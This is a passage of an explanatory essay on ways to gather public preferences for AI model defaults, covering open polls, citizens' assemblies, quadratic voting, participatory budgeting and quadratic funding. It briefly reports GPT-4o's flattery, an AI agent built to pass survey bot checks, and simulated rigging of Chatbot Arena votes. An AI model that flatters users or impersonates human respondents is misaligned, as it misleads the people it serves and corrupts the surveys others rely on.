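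When the researchers asked a model for four answers to the same prompt, in 60 to 80 percent of cases none of the four was traditional, or none was security-minded. In those cases, an annotator who wanted that kind of answer could not have voted for one, even with an equal vote. Mixing answers from all 21 models didn't solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by simply telling a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with at least one security-minded answer rose from 30 to 53 percent. Models could evidently write such answers already, but did so less often by default. Models trained on people's choices from these sets also learned each kind of preference better. This seems to be one of the cheapest improvements available to a developer that wants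 to learn the preferences of more people. OpenAI took a similar approach with its three deliberately varied answers, although it still decided which opinions counted as realistic.

### Open polls and fake voters

Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues all recruited their participants. An open poll can reach more people, but one vote per account isn't the same as one vote per person. If 520 people vote for a change and 480 vote against it, someone with 41 fake accounts can reverse the result. (Fake accounts cause a further problem under quadratic voting.)

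The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the same formula that developers use to fit reward models, so it too counts votes rather than voters. To rig the vote, an attacker has to work out which model wrote which answer. In 2025 a team that included Yangsibo Huang and Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker could do this more than 95 percent of the time. In their simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking noticeably. Another team, led by Rui Min, used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Both teams used simulations, so their results show that the ranking was vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged it.

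Companies can also influence the ranking without fake votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, and it came second. The public version later ranked 32nd. The ranking can mislead even when people vote honestly. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues found that the ranking is very sensitive to which pairs of models people see.

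Inviting and paying a fixed panel makes fake accounts much harder to use, but paid participants may rush through the questions or let an AI answer them. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed nearly all the checks that online surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents. Huang and colleagues reduced nonsense and repetition by making participants vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, but that rule would not stop an AI agent, which can easily cast 30 votes.

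### An independent citizens' assembly

The surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI asked for people's first reactions, and the companies decided what to do with the answers. Citizens' assemblies are meant to improve on both points. Organisers choose members of the public by lottery, give them time to hear evidence and argue with one another, and ask for their recommendations. An assembly could hear OpenAI's worries about tailored political messages before deciding whether to allow them.

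Landemore's August 2026 essay proposes a global process in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months, with regional differences left visible. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referenda where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene it. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would not be enforceable in court, but governments and companies would lose standing by ignoring it.

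The first stage depends heavily on the companies the process is meant to guide, because they would own the chatbots that ask the questions and the models that summarise the replies. Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the summaries could be skewed. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of some leading models were more secular or individualist than those of any society in a survey of 88 countries. She responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. That precedent is less comforting than she suggests, since women in the United States and France waited more than a century for the vote.

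*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, makes a stronger case for independence. The essay is about how fast companies should develop AI, not a model's defaults, and it calls for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that a company's own evaluators can't reassure its rivals when they judge it by limits the company has set. The same reasoning applies to a developer that surveys the public and then reviews the results itself.

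Size is a problem for any global assembly. With 200 members, each would represent about 40 million people. If 55 percent of the world held some view, there would still be about a 7 percent chance that most members of a perfectly random assembly disagreed with it at the start. A survey of 15,000 people measures current opinion much better. Assembly members may also change their minds as they deliberate, as the process intends, but people who did not take part may then no longer recognise the result as theirs.

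Assemblies are also slow. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that they are well suited to stating values and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical faults or responding to emergencies. They could still set limits on emergency action in advance. An assembly could say how a chatbot should treat political questions, but it could hardly have dealt with GPT-4o's flattery in the few days OpenAI took to withdraw the update.

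Even an independent assembly may have little influence. Landemore cites Ireland and France as proof that assemblies can work, but the two countries treated the results differently. After an Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government held a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. France's president promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but the resulting law was considerably weaker. An AI developer has even less obligation than a government to follow an assembly's recommendations.

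Campaigners are still building the basic tools. The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that wants international AI governance to include citizens' deliberation, sent recommendations for the UN's next dialogue on AI in July 2026 and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. But a developer wouldn't have to wait for a global assembly. OpenAI could ask a randomly chosen panel to review its decisions on tailored political content and erotica, and publish its reasons if it still disagreed with the panel.

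## Does quadratic voting reconcile strength of feeling with equality?

When everyone on a panel has one vote, a mild preference counts as much as an urgent one. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed in 2012, lets people cast several votes on the same issue but makes each extra vote cost more than the last. The total cost is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

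In quadratic voting, people get votes by spending either money or credits that the organiser hands out equally. If they spend money, richer people have more influence. Equal credits remove that advantage, but the votes then show only which issues matter most to each person, not who has the most at stake.

### Why the price is squared

A voter who already has v votes pays about 2v for the next one. In return, she gets a slightly better chance of winning. If one more vote has a probability p of changing the result, and winning is worth g to her, the extra vote is worth p × g. She should keep buying until the price of another vote reaches that amount:

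2v = p × g, so v = p × g / 2

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Counting the votes then picks the same winner as adding up everyone's gains.

Suppose a direct default is worth $60 to Ann, while a cautious one is worth $50 to Bob and $30 to Carl. Each of them thinks one more vote has a 10 percent chance of deciding the matter. Ann buys 3 votes for $9, because at that point another vote costs about $6, which is 10 percent of $60. Bob buys 2.5 votes for $6.25 and Carl buys 1.5 for $2.25 (the theory allows fractions). The cautious default wins by 4 votes to 3, the same ratio as the total values of $80 and $60.

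Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price always gives this result. If the cost rose with the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many. If it rose with the number of votes to the power of 1.5, that person would buy sixteen times as many. As the price per vote gets closer to flat, the person who cares most comes to decide everything, while a steeper price pushes everyone toward buying one vote, as in an ordinary election.

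### What the proof assumes

Ann, Bob and Carl would probably disagree about p. If Ann knew that the other two had 4 votes between them, she could buy slightly more than 4 votes for about $16 and get a default worth $60 to her. The best number of votes to buy depends on what other people do, so quadratic voting is not strategyproof.

In a large group, one person's votes rarely change the outcome, and nobody knows exactly how the others will vote. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. The proof covers a choice between two options and assumes that voters are rational and self-interested, and that each knows what the outcome is worth to her. It also assumes that these values are drawn independently at random from a distribution everybody knows. Independence is a strong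 assumption, since people who read the same news or work in the same profession often want the same things.

Even under these assumptions, p is not the same for everyone. Suppose most people favour the cautious default. Each buys only a tiny fraction of a vote because the result looks settled, so a single fanatical supporter of the direct default might find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result. Lalley and Weyl show that such a person can exist, but is about a tenth as likely to appear when there are ten times as many voters.

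### Paying with money

The values in the proof are amounts of money, and willingness to pay rises with income. Someone willing to pay ten times as much buys ten times as many votes, at a hundred times the cost. The squared price gives poorer voters no more protection than adding up people's bids would, because both methods produce the same winner.

This does no harm when rich and poor people are divided over an issue in the same way. But take the earlier example, in which ten people earning $20,000 wanted default A and two earning $200,000 wanted default B. Each richer person would buy ten times as many votes as a poorer person with the same stake. Setting each richer person's stake at 1 gives these results:

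| Stake of each poorer person | Default with the larger total stake | Winner by majority vote | Winner by quadratic voting with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | B | A | B |
| Between 0.2 and 2 | A | A | B |
| Above 2 | A | A | A |

Quadratic voting corrects the majority's mistake in the first row but produces a new one in the second. Which rule does better overall depends on how often each case comes up.

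Another objection is about legitimacy, and it applies even when the result is right. Suppose two developers adopt the same default, one after a vote with equal ballots and the other after selling votes. Users who lost the second vote, unlike those who lost the first, can complain that they had less chance to influence the decision because they had less money.

One reply is that money already influences politics through donations and lobbying, and that selling votes openly might replace some of that influence. There is little evidence that it would, and a formal rule that gives richer people more votes seems worse than an informal advantage that a society can try to reduce. Another reply is to charge richer people more. In the example, a price proportional to income would give people with equal stakes the same number of votes, but the organiser would face the same difficulties as with any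 other correction for income.

The third reply is to stop using money. Lalley and Weyl concede that using real money may be unjust when wealth is unequal. In their 2018 paper, voters instead use "voice credits", which a society could divide equally.

### Paying with equal credits

Suppose a developer gives three people 100 credits each to spend on four of a model's defaults. Dev has diabetes and spends all his credits on direct medical answers. Ella cares equally about all four defaults. Farid mostly wants long answers. In the table, a plus sign marks votes for the first option and a minus sign marks votes for the second.

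| Setting | Dev | Ella | Farid | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers: direct or cautious | +10 | −5 | −3 | +2 | Direct |
| Length: short or long | 0 | +5 | −9 | −4 | Long |
| Tone: plain or warm | 0 | +5 | −1 | +4 | Plain |
| Follow-up questions: never or often | 0 | +5 | +3 | +8 | Never |
| Credits spent | 100 | 100 | 100 | | |

A majority vote would have made medical answers cautious, by two to one. Under quadratic voting, Dev gets his way on the setting he cares about, but he casts only 10 votes in all, while Ella casts 20. If each credit counted as one vote, he would have had 100 votes on medical answers against 34 for the other two. The squaring rule lets a minority win sometimes, but gives voters fewer votes in total if they concentrate their credits on one issue.

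Equal credits largely answer the objection about legitimacy, since all three people had the same opportunity to influence each setting. But they also hide differences in how much people have at stake. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, derive a formula for how people should divide their credits if they think every extra vote is equally likely to matter. With 100 credits, it becomes:

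votes on an issue = 10 × (importance of the issue) / √(sum of the squared importances of all issues)

If every issue mattered 50 times as much to one person, that would not change their votes. The blind user who relies on a chatbot all day would therefore get no extra votes, just as she got no extra weight under Whitfill and Slocum's rescaling.

The problem is smaller if everyone has about the same amount at stake overall, which is more likely when the ballot covers many issues. But a long ballot takes more work to fill in. The choice of issues matters too. If the developer split medical answers into four questions, about symptoms, drugs, diet and test results, Dev could cast only 5 votes on each.

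### Fake accounts and deals

Because the credits required rise with the square of the number of votes, a person can gain votes by pretending to be several people. A person with 100 credits in one account can buy 10 votes on an issue. If she splits them evenly among four accounts, each can buy 5 votes with its 25 credits, for a total of 20. In general, splitting a fixed budget evenly among n accounts multiplies the votes by the square root of n. If each fake account instead receives its own 100 credits, four accounts can cast 40 votes.

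Paying with money doesn't remove this weakness. Someone with four accounts can buy 20 votes for $100, while an honest buyer would pay $400. Both versions therefore need identity checks.

Real people can gain in the same way by making deals. Suppose four voters each care about a different setting and are indifferent to the other three. If they vote separately, each casts 10 votes on one setting. If they agree to cast 5 votes each on each of the four settings, every setting gets 20 votes instead of 10.

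A secret ballot makes such deals harder to keep. If one of the four breaks the agreement and spends all her credits on her own setting, it gets 25 votes instead of 20, and the others can't tell who cheated. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, studied whether the system can withstand problems like collusion, using approximations rather than a full proof. Lalley and Weyl summarise the results as showing that the loss of welfare is rarely more than very small, while *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls the system only "somewhat robust" against certain forms of collusion and fraud. The risk of collusion is probably low for a panel of strangers and higher for an open poll, where a campaign could tell thousands of supporters how to divide their credits.

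### Colorado's budget

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019. They had about $40 million for new programmes, but pending bills would have cost more than $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). The year before, each member had voted for 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. This time, 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and none spent all 100 on one bill, according to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*.

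The vote produced a clear order, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top. Hansen said it gave "a better signal with less noise", although he thought many of the same bills would have received money under any procedure. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead. Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought ranking was the more straightforward way to reach a similar outcome. We can't compare the methods on the same voters and bills, so we can't tell whether Hansen or Zenzinger was right.

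The results were only advisory, and party leaders funded some bills that had done badly, including one to overhaul the sales tax system. A proposal to legalise sports betting also got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had saved their tokens because they expected it to be funded anyway. The theory predicts this, since a vote is worth little when it is unlikely to change the result, so a low total doesn't always show a lack of support.

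Other groups in the legislature adopted the method, including Senate Republicans in 2022, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped launch, built the voting software. In 2023 a conservative think tank sued over the practice, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023). In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous polls violated the state's open-meetings law. House Democrats replaced the polls that spring, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* (2024).

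The ruling was about secrecy, not the quadratic voting rule. But Hansen believed secrecy let members vote without political pressure. A company that consults a panel of users doesn't face the same conflict and could publish the totals while keeping each person's ballot private.

### Does it measure opinions better than a survey?

Most opinion surveys use a Likert scale, on which people choose a level of agreement for each statement, such as "strongly in favour". Nothing stops them from choosing the strongest answer every time. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, tested whether a budget of credits would make people more selective. They asked Americans about ten policies, including gun background checks and a higher minimum wage, and randomly assigned them to a seven-point Likert scale, a quadratic survey with 100 credits, or both in turn. The first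 two groups compare as follows:

| | Likert scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,095 | 1,048 |
| Completion rate | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Share of proposals that people went back and revised | 8% | 35% |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Quarfoot and colleagues take the extra revisions as a sign of more careful thought. That may be partly right, but anyone who runs out of credits has to go back and change something.

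Among the 1,055 people who took both surveys, 13 percent gave strong opinions on at least eight of the ten proposals on the Likert scale, compared with 7 percent when they used credits, counting three or more votes as a strong opinion. Credits also showed differences among strong supporters. On the Likert scale, people asked for information about how to take action on 42 percent of the proposals they supported most strongly. The overall rate for strong supporters was almost the same in the quadratic survey, but it was lower among people who cast three votes and higher among those who cast more. Asking for information only required ticking a box, which is much less than taking action.

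Some of quadratic voting's benefit may come simply from asking people what matters to them. In a later experiment, the researcher Charlotte Cavaillé and her co-authors added a version of the Likert survey that also asked how important each issue was to the respondent. Both this version and quadratic voting were better than the plain scale at identifying people who cared enough to act on their opinions. A developer that finds credits too complicated could therefore get some of the benefit by adding a question about importance.

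*I can show what I really like*, a 2021 paper by Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, also described by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), participants gave their opinions in a survey and decided how to donate $35. Quadratic answers matched the donations better than Likert answers did, as long as people had enough credits. This is stronger evidence than a request for information, since the donations cost money. But all these experiments measured how well a survey captures one person's priorities, and none tested whether a group makes better decisions.

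### The test on California propositions

Casella and Sanchez did test group decisions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four measures that campaigners hoped to put on the state ballot. The measures concerned bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the measures to show how important each was to them.

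About half of the participants then used a simplified form of quadratic voting that didn't require them to calculate squares. Each person chose one of four bundles: four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. This closely approximates quadratic pricing, under which each bundle would cost between 4 and 4.5 credits. The other half used storable votes, which gave them an ordinary vote on each measure and one bonus vote to add to any measure. To make the choices matter, the researchers promised $250 for each measure that passed, to go to an organisation supporting it.

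Neither method changed any of the four results. The closest was on immigration, where the quadratic group rejected the measure by 136 people to 130 and by 124.6 weighted votes to 124.4.

Four results are too few to judge a voting method, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 new electorates by repeatedly drawing people at random from each group. They scored each method on a scale where 0 percent is the expected result of a coin toss and 100 percent means the side with more points always wins. In the quadratic group, majority voting scored 94 percent and quadratic voting 98 percent. With the two groups combined, majority voting scored 89 percent, storable votes 94 percent and quadratic voting 97 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

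In about 30 percent of the simulations of the quadratic group, a minority won at least one measure. In about 31 percent of those cases, the change lowered the total. The gains were small because majority voting already did well on these measures. The gains could be larger on defaults that matter enormously to a few people, but equal credits would capture only part of them. The points in this study had the same limitation, since everyone had 100 however much was at stake for them overall.

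### Can voters manage it?

Several people found quadratic voting confusing. Hansen said some Colorado lawmakers "had to remind themselves what a square was". In California, 40 percent of participants in the quadratic group chose the single heaviest vote, although in theory this was the best choice for only 24 percent of them. They may have misunderstood what they gave up by concentrating their votes, or just liked the idea of making one vote count.

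Leftover credits can also cause problems. Quarfoot and colleagues found that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a proposal. They suspect that some bought a single vote on an issue they had no opinion about to use up their budget. A developer might then see mild support for a default that people don't care about. Letting people keep unused credits for a later vote could help.

Software can make quadratic voting easier by doing the arithmetic, but people still have to decide how much each issue matters compared with all the others. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, designed a website that asks people to sort the options into positive, neutral and negative piles before spending credits. They compared it with a plain list in a laboratory study of 41 people, using ballots with 6 or 24 options. People who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped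 around the list less. In interviews, they described thinking more about their preferences and less about operating the page. The study is small, and even its longer ballot had far fewer options than Colorado's 107 bills or the 136 proposals in a Taiwanese government competition that used quadratic voting in 2019.

Storable votes are easier to explain, and they gave much of the same benefit in California. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better on their data when everyone also cast an ordinary vote on each measure, because this limited the effect of people who put too much on one issue. For an ordinary panel of users, a sensible start might be one vote on each default plus a bonus vote or two.

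### Could it set a model's defaults?

No AI developer is publicly known to have used quadratic voting to decide how a model should behave, and the studies above concern bills, public policies and donations. Researchers have explored other ways to improve how RLHF combines preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions personalised models, Nash learning and training to benefit the worst-off group, among others.

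Quadratic voting could still supply information that ordinary preference labels leave out. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of the medical error and the two prompts with better style, an annotator with 100 credits would probably spend them all on 10 votes for correcting the error, without naming a sum of money.

The method may be more useful for consulting the public. If OpenAI had given participants in its 2025 survey credits to spend, they could have shown whether they cared more about the rules on erotica or those on political content. OpenAI would have learned which disagreements mattered most to each participant, but not whether one participant had more at stake than another.

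A developer would need to be careful about what it put on the ballot. Hardly anyone would spend credits to keep the rule against helping people make bombs, because everyone expects it to stay. A small group that wanted to remove the rule could then outvote everyone else, much as a fanatic could in Lalley and Weyl's model.

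## What happens when everyone gets an equal budget to spend?

Quadratic voting doesn't account for what each option costs to carry out. Training data costs money, so a developer with $1 million for new preference labels has to choose between, say, coding questions, medical questions and Hindi. The developer could let users decide by giving each an equal share of the money to spend.

Cities and charities have tried several ways of giving everyone an equal budget to spend. These work well when people want different things that can coexist, but badly when one person's purchase undoes another's, which can easily happen inside a single AI model.

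### Porto Alegre

In participatory budgeting, residents or members vote directly on how to spend a shared budget. Porto Alegre, Brazil, developed the best-known version after the Workers' Party took the mayor's office in 1989. Abers, Brandão and colleagues (2018), in *Porto Alegre*, describe the yearly cycle. The city held open assemblies in 16 regions, where residents proposed works such as sewers and paved streets. Each region elected delegates in proportion to attendance, and the delegates ranked its proposals. A citywide council, with two members from each region, set the rules for dividing the money among regions, and the city then carried out each region's projects in ranked order.

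Nobody had a personal budget, and people who didn't attend the meetings had no say. Low earners and non-white residents were overrepresented among participants. In 1998, about 30 percent of participants earned less than twice the minimum wage, compared with 11 percent of the city's population. In 1995, 27 percent were non-white, compared with 15 percent of the city. But the very poorest took part less, probably because they had less time and information.

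Spending changed too. The share of households with sewer connections rose from 46 percent in 1989 to 85 percent in 2002, partly because the city spent more on infrastructure overall. But spending per person also favoured the poorest regions.

Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, looked for the same pattern across Brazilian municipalities between 1990 and 2004. Municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting raised the share of their budgets going to health and sanitation by 2 to 3 percentage points, without spending more in total. Infant deaths fell by one to two per 1,000, or 5 to 10 percent of the 1990 rate. Mayors chose whether to adopt the process, and those who did might have spent more on sanitation anyway, but the result held up when Gonçalves checked for this. An article in Good Authority estimates a larger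 fall, of almost 20 percent, in places that had used the process for more than eight years. It also finds stronger effects under Workers' Party mayors, so the commitment of the people in charge seems to matter.

Porto Alegre's list of projects was a government promise with no legal force. After the Workers' Party lost the city in 2004, later mayors gave participatory budgeting less priority, and in 2017 a new mayor suspended it for two years. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* attributes the decline to legal changes that left mayors with less discretion over their budgets. A developer that let users spend its labelling budget could take the money back just as easily.

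### The Method of Equal Shares

Most cities that use participatory budgeting now hold a vote and fund the most popular projects until the money runs out. A majority can then take the whole budget. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, propose the Method of Equal Shares instead. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. The shares exist only in the calculation, so nobody receives any cash.
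2. For each project, check whether its supporters can pay for it out of what they have left. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who runs short pays what she has and the others cover the rest.
3. Fund the affordable project that costs each supporter least, and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

Suppose ten people share $100 for training data. Six want three batches of coding labels at $30 each, and the other four want one batch of Hindi labels at $40.

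| Batch | Supporters | Cost | Funding by vote count | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 6 | $30 | Bought | Bought, at $5 each |
| Coding 2 | 6 | $30 | Bought | Bought, at $5 each |
| Coding 3 | 6 | $30 | Bought | Not bought |
| Hindi | 4 | $40 | Not bought | Bought, at $10 each |

Funding by vote count spends $90 on coding and leaves $10, which isn't enough for the Hindi batch. Under Equal Shares, everyone starts with $10. The six coders spend their combined $60 on two batches, and the four Hindi speakers have exactly the $40 they need to fund theirs.

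The method also works when people give projects points. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) defines a price per point, ρ, at which a project's supporters can just pay for it:

Σ min(bᵢ, ρuᵢ) = cost

Here bᵢ is what person i has left and uᵢ is how many points she gave the batch. If a $12 batch gets five points from one person and one point from another, ρ is $2 per point, and they pay $10 and $2. If the first person has only $8 left, she pays all of it, ρ rises to $4 per point, and the second person pays $4. The method funds the batch with the lowest ρ first.

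Peters and colleagues prove that a group with common interests gets something close to what it could have bought with its share of the budget. However, the guarantee covers only the best-served member of the group. Suppose Hana, one of the four Hindi speakers, also votes for the coding batches. Seven people then buy two of those batches, each paying $4.29 per batch, which leaves Hana with $1.43. The Hindi supporters have $31.43 between them and can't afford their batch. The guarantee holds because Hana got two batches she likes, but the other three got nothing.

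That would leave $40 unspent, a common problem. In real elections, the method on its own spends an average of only 45 percent of the budget, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Organisers therefore usually add a completion rule. A common one raises everyone's share a little at a time and reruns the method, stopping just before the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. In Hana's case, this raises the shares to $13. The seven coding supporters can then afford their third batch, while the Hindi supporters are still 86 cents short. The result is three coding batches and no Hindi, the same as under vote counting.

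If Hana cared most about Hindi, she should have hidden her support for coding. The other six would have bought two coding batches without her, and she would have had her full $10 to spend on Hindi. So Equal Shares is not strategyproof.

### Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka used Equal Shares in April 2023 to spend 1 million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. Its 6,586 voters could support as many of the 64 projects as they liked. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues (2023) compare the result with what the usual rule would have produced from the same ballots:

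| | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of the projects they supported | 18% | 28% |
| Average number of supported projects funded per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from any resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

Equal Shares funded eleven projects in place of four that the usual rule would have funded. The four averaged 363 votes each and the eleven only 219, but the eleven were cheaper and served people who would otherwise have got little. The comparison comes from a team that included the method's inventors, and people might have voted differently under the usual rule. Still, far fewer voters were left with nothing under Equal Shares.

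The rule also produced results that needed explaining. A nature trail costing 100,000 złoty failed because its supporters had only 93,900 left. Many of them had also voted for a more popular project to restore green areas, and part of their shares had already gone to it.

Aarau, in Switzerland, used the method two months later to divide 50,000 francs. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, ten more than the usual rule would have. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, they came from every district, whereas the usual rule would have funded only projects in the centre or for the whole city. Some popular ideas went unfunded. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that Equal Shares is likely to leave out some of the four most popular projects.

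The city's own report is more sober. Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025), in *Stadtidee*, say that about 1,700 people voted, against a target of 5,000, and that the method was hard to explain. Residents still leaned towards keeping it, with an average score of 6.5 out of 10. By January 2025 Aarau had spent about 29,000 francs on the projects and twice as much on running and publicising the process, not counting staff time. Some of that overhead came from doing it for the first time.

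Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, reran 35 of the city's budgets and found that Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness but slightly worse on voters' total satisfaction.

A developer could run a labelling budget in much the same way. It would publish a list of batches with prices, give users points to distribute, and use the method to choose which batches to fund. But users may not know which batches would improve the model. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) presents a version designed for public grants that may help. Participants vote with points, and small groups also assess the proposals against goals they have set together. Both the votes and the assessments count as spending power, and each participant gets a receipt that shows how the votes led to the result. Receipts seem especially useful for training data,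 since users can't see a batch of labels the way residents of Wieliczka can see a new meadow.

### Feeding America's auction

Under Equal Shares, a formula spends people's money for them. Participants bid for themselves at Feeding America, an American charity that distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to 210 regional food banks.

Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue for food from the charity, which gave each about the same weight per client. But *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) explains that the charity supplied only a quarter of their food and knew little about the rest. So it would offer potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them.

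Prendergast, an economist, helped design the replacement. Each food bank receives an artificial currency, called shares, in proportion to need, which depends mainly on the number of poor people in its area. Twice every weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need. Food banks can save their shares or bid jointly, and smaller ones can borrow. They can also bid less than zero for an unwanted load, which means they receive shares for taking it.

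Many food bank directors distrusted markets. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan and sat on the design committee, told Prendergast that he was a socialist and opposed the idea. Arnold later became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

The auction showed, as the queue had not, that food banks would pay as much for a pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most already had plenty of produce. Food banks with good supplies of their own bought small amounts of expensive food and left many of their shares unspent, which kept prices down for the others. As a result, the worse-supplied food banks got 66 percent more of the cheaper foods than before and 10 percent more of the expensive ones. A later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year.

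So prices can work without unequal budgets, though the food banks' budgets weren't strictly equal. A food bank with twice the need got twice the shares. This partly solves a problem with equal credits in quadratic voting, where people with more at stake get no extra votes. But Feeding America has to measure need with a formula before the auction, and a developer would have to find its own formula.

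A developer could auction its annotators' time. Each week, associations of nurses, teachers or blind users would bid for labelling hours, using tokens allotted by how many people they represent and how much those people depend on the model. Prendergast gives two main reasons why the food auction worked. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses today can wait for tomorrow, and food banks last long enough to benefit from waiting. A developer that trains models continually could offer a steady flow of labelling hours. An established nurses' association could wait for the hours it wanted, but a loose group of users who dislike a model's tone probably couldn't.

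A bigger difference between labels and food is that a truckload of cereal feeds only the clients of the food banks that win it, while a batch of labels changes the model for everyone. If nurses and patients both want better advice on drug doses, each group may save its tokens and hope the other will buy the labels. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Hana's reason to keep quiet about coding was a mild case of it.

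### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose a way to make people pay for things that also benefit others. People donate to the projects they value, and a sponsor, such as a government or foundation, adds matching money. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The match therefore depends heavily on the number of donors:

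| Donations | Project receives | Sponsor's part |
|---|---|---|
| $100 from one person | $100 | $0 |
| $25 from each of 4 people | $400 | $300 |
| $1 from each of 100 people | $10,000 | $9,900 |

To see why the rule takes this form, suppose that one more dollar for a project would be worth 10 cents to each of 100 people. Together they would gain $10, but none of them would give a dollar to get 10 cents back. Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from person i adds about √F/√cᵢ dollars to the project. If all 100 have given the same amount, that comes to $100, so each person would gain $10 by giving another dollar and therefore gives more. She stops when another dollar for the project is worth only 1 cent to her, and so $1 to all 100 people together. Funding should stop there because any further dollar would cost more than it was worth to the group.

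The proof measures benefits in money and assumes that society has already distributed resources fairly. If it hasn't, richer donors have more influence, although the square root limits their advantage. Someone who gives 100 times as much adds only ten times as much to the sum inside the brackets. A developer could remove this advantage by giving everyone the same number of tokens to donate.

Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose two project owners have $100 each. If each gives it all to her own project, both projects get $100 and no match. If each gives $50 to both projects, both get $200. The sponsor pays the extra $200 only because the owners made a deal. If ten owners split their money this way, each project would get $1,000. Either of the two owners could cheat by taking the other's $50 and putting all her own money into her own project. But *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*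 (2020) points out that projects on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that uses the rule, can take part in every round, so an owner who cheats may find no partner in the next one. Larger deals can stay profitable even if some members cheat.

Fake accounts work in the same way. Splitting a fixed sum among n accounts multiplies a project's money by n, whereas in quadratic voting it multiplies votes only by the square root of n. To check identity, Gitcoin asks users for social media accounts and a payment in tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). This makes fake accounts more expensive but doesn't prevent deals between real people.

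Gitcoin has also tried to take donors' social groups into account, presumably because people who know each other can make deals more easily. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports that Gitcoin first looked for public records of the events donors had attended and the organisations they belonged to. Only about 20 percent of donors had such records, so Gitcoin inferred the groups from donations instead.

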